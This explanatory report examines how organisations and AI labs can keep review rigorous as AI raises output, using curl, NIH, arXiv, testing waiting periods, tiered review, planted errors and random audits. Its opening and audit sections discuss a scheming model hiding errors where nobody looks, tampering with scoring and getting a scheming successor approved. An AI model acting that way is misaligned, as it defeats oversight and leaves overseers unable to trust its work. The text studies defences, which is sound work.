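Detection rates from other fields are a poor guide here because a scheming model would put its errors where it expected nobody to look. A tired programmer's errors fall more or less anywhere, so a reviewer who checks a random half of the work will find about half of the detectable errors. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection and that a more determined agent could tamper with the scoring.

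The risk also builds up over generations. If each model helps to assess the next, and each handover carries an independent 5% chance that a scheming successor is approved, the chance of ten safe handovers in a row is about 60% (0.95 to the tenth power). The figure would be higher if handovers tended to fail for the same reasons, and lower if the gap between the models and the people checking them grew. Early mistakes would do the most harm, because a scheming model would then help to produce the evidence about every later model.

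## Which measures keep review rigorous as output grows?

Turning work away protects reviewers from junk, but it helps much less when most of what arrives is good. The open-source project curl found this out in 2026, when it stopped paying for reports of security flaws and soon received them at more than twice the previous year's rate. Organizations can also reserve time for testing, assign people to the riskiest items, or let reviewers stop a release. To find out whether these measures work, they have to track how many errors their reviewers catch.

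### Limiting what comes in

curl is a free tool for transferring data, with billions of installations. For years it ran a bug bounty, a program that pays people who report security flaws. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, in *curl bug-bounty stats*, counted 477 reports over the program's earlier years, about six a month, and roughly 15% of them described real vulnerabilities.

AI then made it easy to write a convincing report about a flaw that didn't exist. By January 2026, the share of curl's vulnerability reports that were confirmed had fallen below 5%, according to *curl возобновляет приём отчётов об уязвимостях после месячного перерыва* (2026), a Russian news report. According to LWN, a Linux news site, curl had already tried milder remedies. It made reporters declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. It also banned reporters, but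 they could open a new account the next day.

On February 1, 2026, curl ended the rewards. The number of reports fell for a few weeks, as Stenberg noted in *[Daniel's week] February 12, 2026*. By April, reports were arriving at a little over twice the 2025 rate, and most were of decent quality, he wrote in *[Daniel's week] April 11, 2026*. The confirmed share was back to about 15%, according to daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), a summary of another of his posts.

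The closure may have put off people who wanted easy money, but it probably doesn't explain most of the improvement. More than twenty other open-source projects told Stenberg they were also getting more reports of decent quality, which suggests that the AI tools had improved.

Good security reports turned out to be harder for the curl project to handle than junk. Stenberg (2026) writes in *High volume AI vulnerability reports* that each report takes hours or days to assess, better ones take longer, and few include a fix. The project refused all security reports in July to let its team rest, although Stenberg accepted that attackers would probably stay active. In October, about ten new reports a day arrived for a week or so, and that month's release fixed 24 vulnerabilities, according to Stenberg's *curl 8.23.0*. If the project had refused those reports permanently, the flaws would have remained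 for attackers to find.

That autumn curl also limited each contributor to two open pull requests at a time, whether or not they used AI, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*. This kind of limit adjusts to the reviewers' pace. If a review takes one week, a contributor can submit at most two changes a week, and if it takes two weeks, the maximum falls to one a week. People can get around the limit by opening more accounts or by packing several changes into one request, which makes that request harder to review.

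Since September 2025, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, has accepted at most six applications per investigator in a calendar year, excluding some types such as training and conference grants (UCSF, *NOT-OD-25-132 NIH Announces Proposal limits for AI and Submissions*). NIH had evidence that AI tools had enabled investigators to submit more than 40 distinct applications. But it acknowledged in its Federal Register notice (2025) that relatively few investigators averaged more than six a year.

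A cap that affects so few people can stop extreme cases without reducing the total much. If ten of 1,000 investigators submit 40 applications each and the rest submit two, a limit of six cuts the total from 2,380 to 2,040. If AI then leads everyone else to submit three, the total rises to 3,030 without anyone breaking the rule. A lower limit would save more work but would also turn away good proposals. Investigators could get around either limit by asking a colleague to apply in their place.

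arXiv, where researchers post papers before peer review, restricted a whole category of work. In 2025 it stopped accepting computer science review articles and position papers unless a journal or conference had already accepted them after peer review. Many of the reviews it had been receiving were "little more than annotated bibliographies", as arXiv put it in an announcement quoted by 404 Media. The rule spares arXiv's moderators, but it passes the checking to journals and conferences that have too few reviewers themselves. Some papers also just moved elsewhere, or at least could: Stanford Libraries invited the university's authors to post such work in its own repository.

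An AI lab can reduce the amount of work its safety reviewers receive by developing models more slowly. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose capping the share of computing power that a company spends on making models more capable. In their example, that share falls from 66% to 20%. Reviewers would have fewer or smaller advances to examine at a time, but the company would bear a heavy commercial cost if its rivals did not do the same. A lab could also evade the cap by labeling capability research as something else.

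### Protecting time for testing

A minimum testing period stops a lab from shortening review to meet a launch date. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluation methods, as miclchen notes in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. METR got access to GPT-5 four weeks before its release in August 2025 and spent three of those weeks actively evaluating it.

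A testing period before release does not cover a lab's own earlier use of the model. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that internal use could itself pose unacceptable risks, from misuse or from the model's own behavior. In November 2026 annawang, in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, proposed a rule to deal with this:

- The lab files a hash, a short fingerprint of the model's exact weights, with an auditor.
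- For a set number of days, starting at 10 and possibly rising to 90, staff may use that version only for safety testing.
- The rule covers a family of models once any version is substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait.
- In an emergency, the auditor can release one named version early to deal with a specific incident.

The lab may keep training during the wait. annawang decided against blocking the next version because that would give labs a reason to submit fewer versions for testing.

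The hash matters because a lab could otherwise test one model and use another. *Safety Cases We Can Check Together* (Tang, 2026) points out that outsiders cannot currently confirm which system a lab tested. Changing even a few weights produces a different hash, so an auditor with access to the deployed model would notice the change. Detecting secret use is harder. Dean and Larsen suggest that logs of a company's computing could help verify a waiting period, but they consider basic logs too easy to manipulate without further safeguards.

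annawang has not yet settled the proposal's penalty for a lab that wrongly treats a model as exempt, how quickly officials would have to confirm an emergency exception, or when the clock starts. Accepting the hash of a "sufficiently similar" earlier version would save labs time, but a lab could then file early and change the model afterward.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that a waiting period of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate a delay of about four months for superintelligence, a later milestone. The delay is limited because researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly behind. Both forecasts rely on modeling by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group,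 so they are not independent, and neither measures how much waiting would improve safety.

### Do ten days still mean ten days?

When software does much of the testing, a fixed waiting period probably allows more scrutiny of known dangers that have a ready-made test. But some problems appear only when a model works for a long time. In 14 days, a lab can run a thousand week-long tasks side by side but only two in a row. If the first batch reveals a problem, the lab has time for only one follow-up. annawang expects such problems to become more common and would lengthen the waiting period for that reason.

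Setting review time in days also doesn't determine how much human attention each model gets. Five testers working for ten days can give one model 50 person-days, but if they split that time evenly between two models, each gets only 25. A lab that released models faster could therefore follow the rule while its staff spent half as much time examining each one.

A requirement based on results would avoid this. The lab could be required to answer certain questions about a model, with a minimum amount of human work, before anyone uses it. On its own, such a rule rewards a lab for deciding quickly that it has the answers. A fixed wait removes that reward, because a lab gains nothing by finishing on day three if nobody may use the model until day ten. The two requirements therefore work better together than either does alone.

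A wait also does little good if nobody is looking for problems. *Nothing Installs at Our Company Until It's a Week Old* (Jurković, 2026) describes a company that waits until most new software packages are seven days old before installing them, to avoid versions that attackers have tampered with. In its first twelve days the system refused 71 downloads, and the ones Jurković looked at were harmless. The delay helps because other people examine or install the packages during that week. If everyone waited and nobody examined them, the packages would be no better checked after a week.

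A model that stays inside a lab has no outside users to find its faults. *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (Patel, 2026) therefore proposes requiring labs to release each model to the public for at least 90 days before using it to build a successor. Millions of users would find failures that a few dozen testers missed, but they would also bear the consequences of those failures. That risk might be reasonable for a model that sometimes misleads people, but not for one that could help someone make a biological weapon.

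### Sending people to the riskiest work

Tiering means deciding in advance which items need a careful human review and which need only a lighter check. In October 2026, curl began to handle only high and critical vulnerabilities in private and moved the rest to its public issue tracker, where anyone can help assess them. Stenberg (2026) reports in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that the team could quickly tell that more than 90% of recent submissions were below high severity. He expects the work per report to stay the same but hopes that more people will share it. The drawback is that attackers get slightly more time to exploit the minor flaws.

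Tiered review depends on how well the risk labels identify dangerous changes. Suppose a team can either give 1,000 changes a quick look that catches 35% of serious errors, or give 250 of them a careful review that catches 80% of the serious errors in those 250.

| Share of serious errors that fall in the 250 changes | Share of all serious errors caught |
|---|---|
| 90% | 72% |
| 60% | 48% |
| 44% | 35%, the same as a quick look at everything |
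| 25%, no better than chance | 20% |

Tiering is worthwhile here even if the labels are only moderately good on average. But if the team always labels one type of dangerous change as safe, it will catch none of those errors, however careful its reviewers are. OpenAI made a similar mistake when it underestimated what the model behind the Hugging Face break-in could do and left its monitoring off.

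It also matters who assigns the label. Stenberg says people who report flaws to curl almost never understate them and are more likely to exaggerate, so he isn't worried that a grave flaw will be reported as a minor one. In November, an automated scan by Anthropic that curl had requested delivered 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email, according to Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*. The project accepted five as vulnerabilities, all of low severity, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs.

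Developers have a reason to call their code changes minor, since that gets them approved sooner. A lab has a similar incentive if it can avoid a waiting period by judging that its new model isn't a major advance. In these cases, someone other than the developer or lab should assign the label, and someone should recheck a random sample of the work labeled safe.

A label can also stop being useful for choosing which changes get closer review once it applies to most of them. Amazon requires a senior engineer to approve AI-assisted changes. That rule would be a poor filter at the company that doubled its output, where about 90% of pull requests were at least partly AI-made by April 2026.

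### Planting errors

Planted errors, often called seeded errors, give only an estimate of the detection rate. If reviewers find 30 of 50, the estimate is 60%. The 95% margin of error is roughly

1.96 × √(*d* × (1 − *d*) / *n*),

where *d* is the estimated rate and *n* is the number of planted errors. Here it comes to about 14 percentage points, so the true rate could easily be anywhere from 46% to 74%. That is precise enough to reveal a collapse but not a gradual decline. To have an 80% chance of noticing a fall from 60% to 50%, the organization would need to plant about 390 errors before the change and 390 after it.

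The detection rate also gives an estimate of how many real errors remain. If the same reviewers found 12 real errors, there were probably about 20 in total, so about eight remain. This works only if the planted errors are about as hard to find as the real ones.

Airports have used a version of this, called threat image projection, for years. Software adds a picture of a weapon or bomb to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. Whether the screener flags it or misses it, the system then reveals that it was a test. Supervisors learn how each screener performs on an ordinary shift, and screeners get immediate feedback on errors they would otherwise never hear about. The added images also make threats less rare, which should help because people tend to overlook things that hardly ever appear.

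Screeners can learn to recognize the artificial images, though, so airports have to keep renewing them. A software team or AI lab would have the same problem, especially with AI reviewers, which a developer might train on past tests. Planted errors also take time to make, and someone must remove them all before the work goes into use. Reviewers should at least know that tests take place. In 2021, Linux kernel maintainers banned contributions from the University of Minnesota after researchers there sent them deliberately flawed changes without asking.

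Planting errors to test reviewers is more practical than it used to be, because AI can easily write realistic errors in large numbers. The method's main gap is that nobody can plant errors that nobody has thought of.

### Auditing a random sample

In a random audit, an organization re-examines randomly chosen items that passed review, this time more carefully. If the failure rate were 1%, the chance of finding no failures in *n* items would be 0.99^*n*, which drops below 5% at 299. So an organization that audits 299 items and finds no failures can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of its approved items are faulty.

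| Failure rate to rule out | Clean items needed if auditors recognize every faulty item | Clean items needed if they recognize 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 99 |
| 1% | 299 | 498 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,992 |

These numbers hardly depend on how much the organization produces, so the auditing work does not have to grow with output. An audit of 299 items supports the same conclusion whether the organization approved 10,000 changes or a million. At two hours per item, it would take one person about 15 weeks. Authors and reviewers also can't tell which items the auditors will choose, so they can't save their effort for those. That unpredictability makes random audits useful against an AI system that hides errors in items it predicts will go unchecked, provided the auditors can recognize the errors.

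Even at a constant failure rate, more output means more failures. A rate just under 1% could mean nearly 100 faulty items among 10,000 and nearly 10,000 among a million. Like spot checks of agents' logs, audits are nearly useless against a single catastrophic error. They can show that routine review is sound, but the most dangerous items still need individual review.

### Letting reviewers stop the work

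Reviewers are less likely to rush if their pay and promotion don't depend on how much the organization produces. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model supports giving review to separate staff on fixed pay, but they may know the work less well and could still depend on the same managers for their jobs.

The best evidence that independence improves checking comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own auditors. In an experiment by the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues, published in 2013, some auditors were instead assigned to factories at random, paid from a central fund and subject to repeat checks. These auditors reported pollution more truthfully, and the factories they audited then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much of the improvement each change caused.

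Outside evaluators at AI labs do not yet have all of this independence. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. It proposes that evaluators work inside labs with the same access as employees. Apollo stands to gain from this proposal because it is becoming an embedded evaluator, but its point about timing is sound. Evaluators who spend months inside a company may still come to share its concern about deadlines, or soften their findings to keep their access.

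Access also doesn't give embedded evaluators the power to stop anything. Amodei wants legislation to require these evaluators at all frontier AI companies, and Anthropic has already begun to work with some. He would also let the government block releases and internal use that pose an unacceptable risk. Lifland supports giving the government this power despite expecting many disputed decisions, because the alternative is to trust companies to judge their own work.

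Software companies can use an error budget, a practice Google's reliability engineers popularized, to stop releases without relying on anyone's judgment on the day. A service that promises to be available 99.9% of the time has a budget of about 43 minutes of failure in a 30-day month. Once the service has used up those minutes, the team releases only fixes until the service is back within its limit. This gives developers their own reason to want careful review, since failures delay their next launch.

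The budget works because outages are frequent, visible and usually reversible. A lab cannot wait for its models to cause catastrophes, but it could set limits on earlier warning signs, such as unread monitoring alerts or planted errors that reviewers miss, and start no new work once it exceeds them.

The limit has to allow for chance. If a lab halted work whenever reviewers found fewer than half of 50 planted errors, a team with a true detection rate of 60% would be halted needlessly about 6% of the time. A team whose rate had fallen to 50% would avoid a halt more than half the time. Planting more errors would make both mistakes less likely. People can also get around an error budget by reclassifying failures or persuading an executive to make an exception, so someone outside the product team should keep the count and publish every exception.
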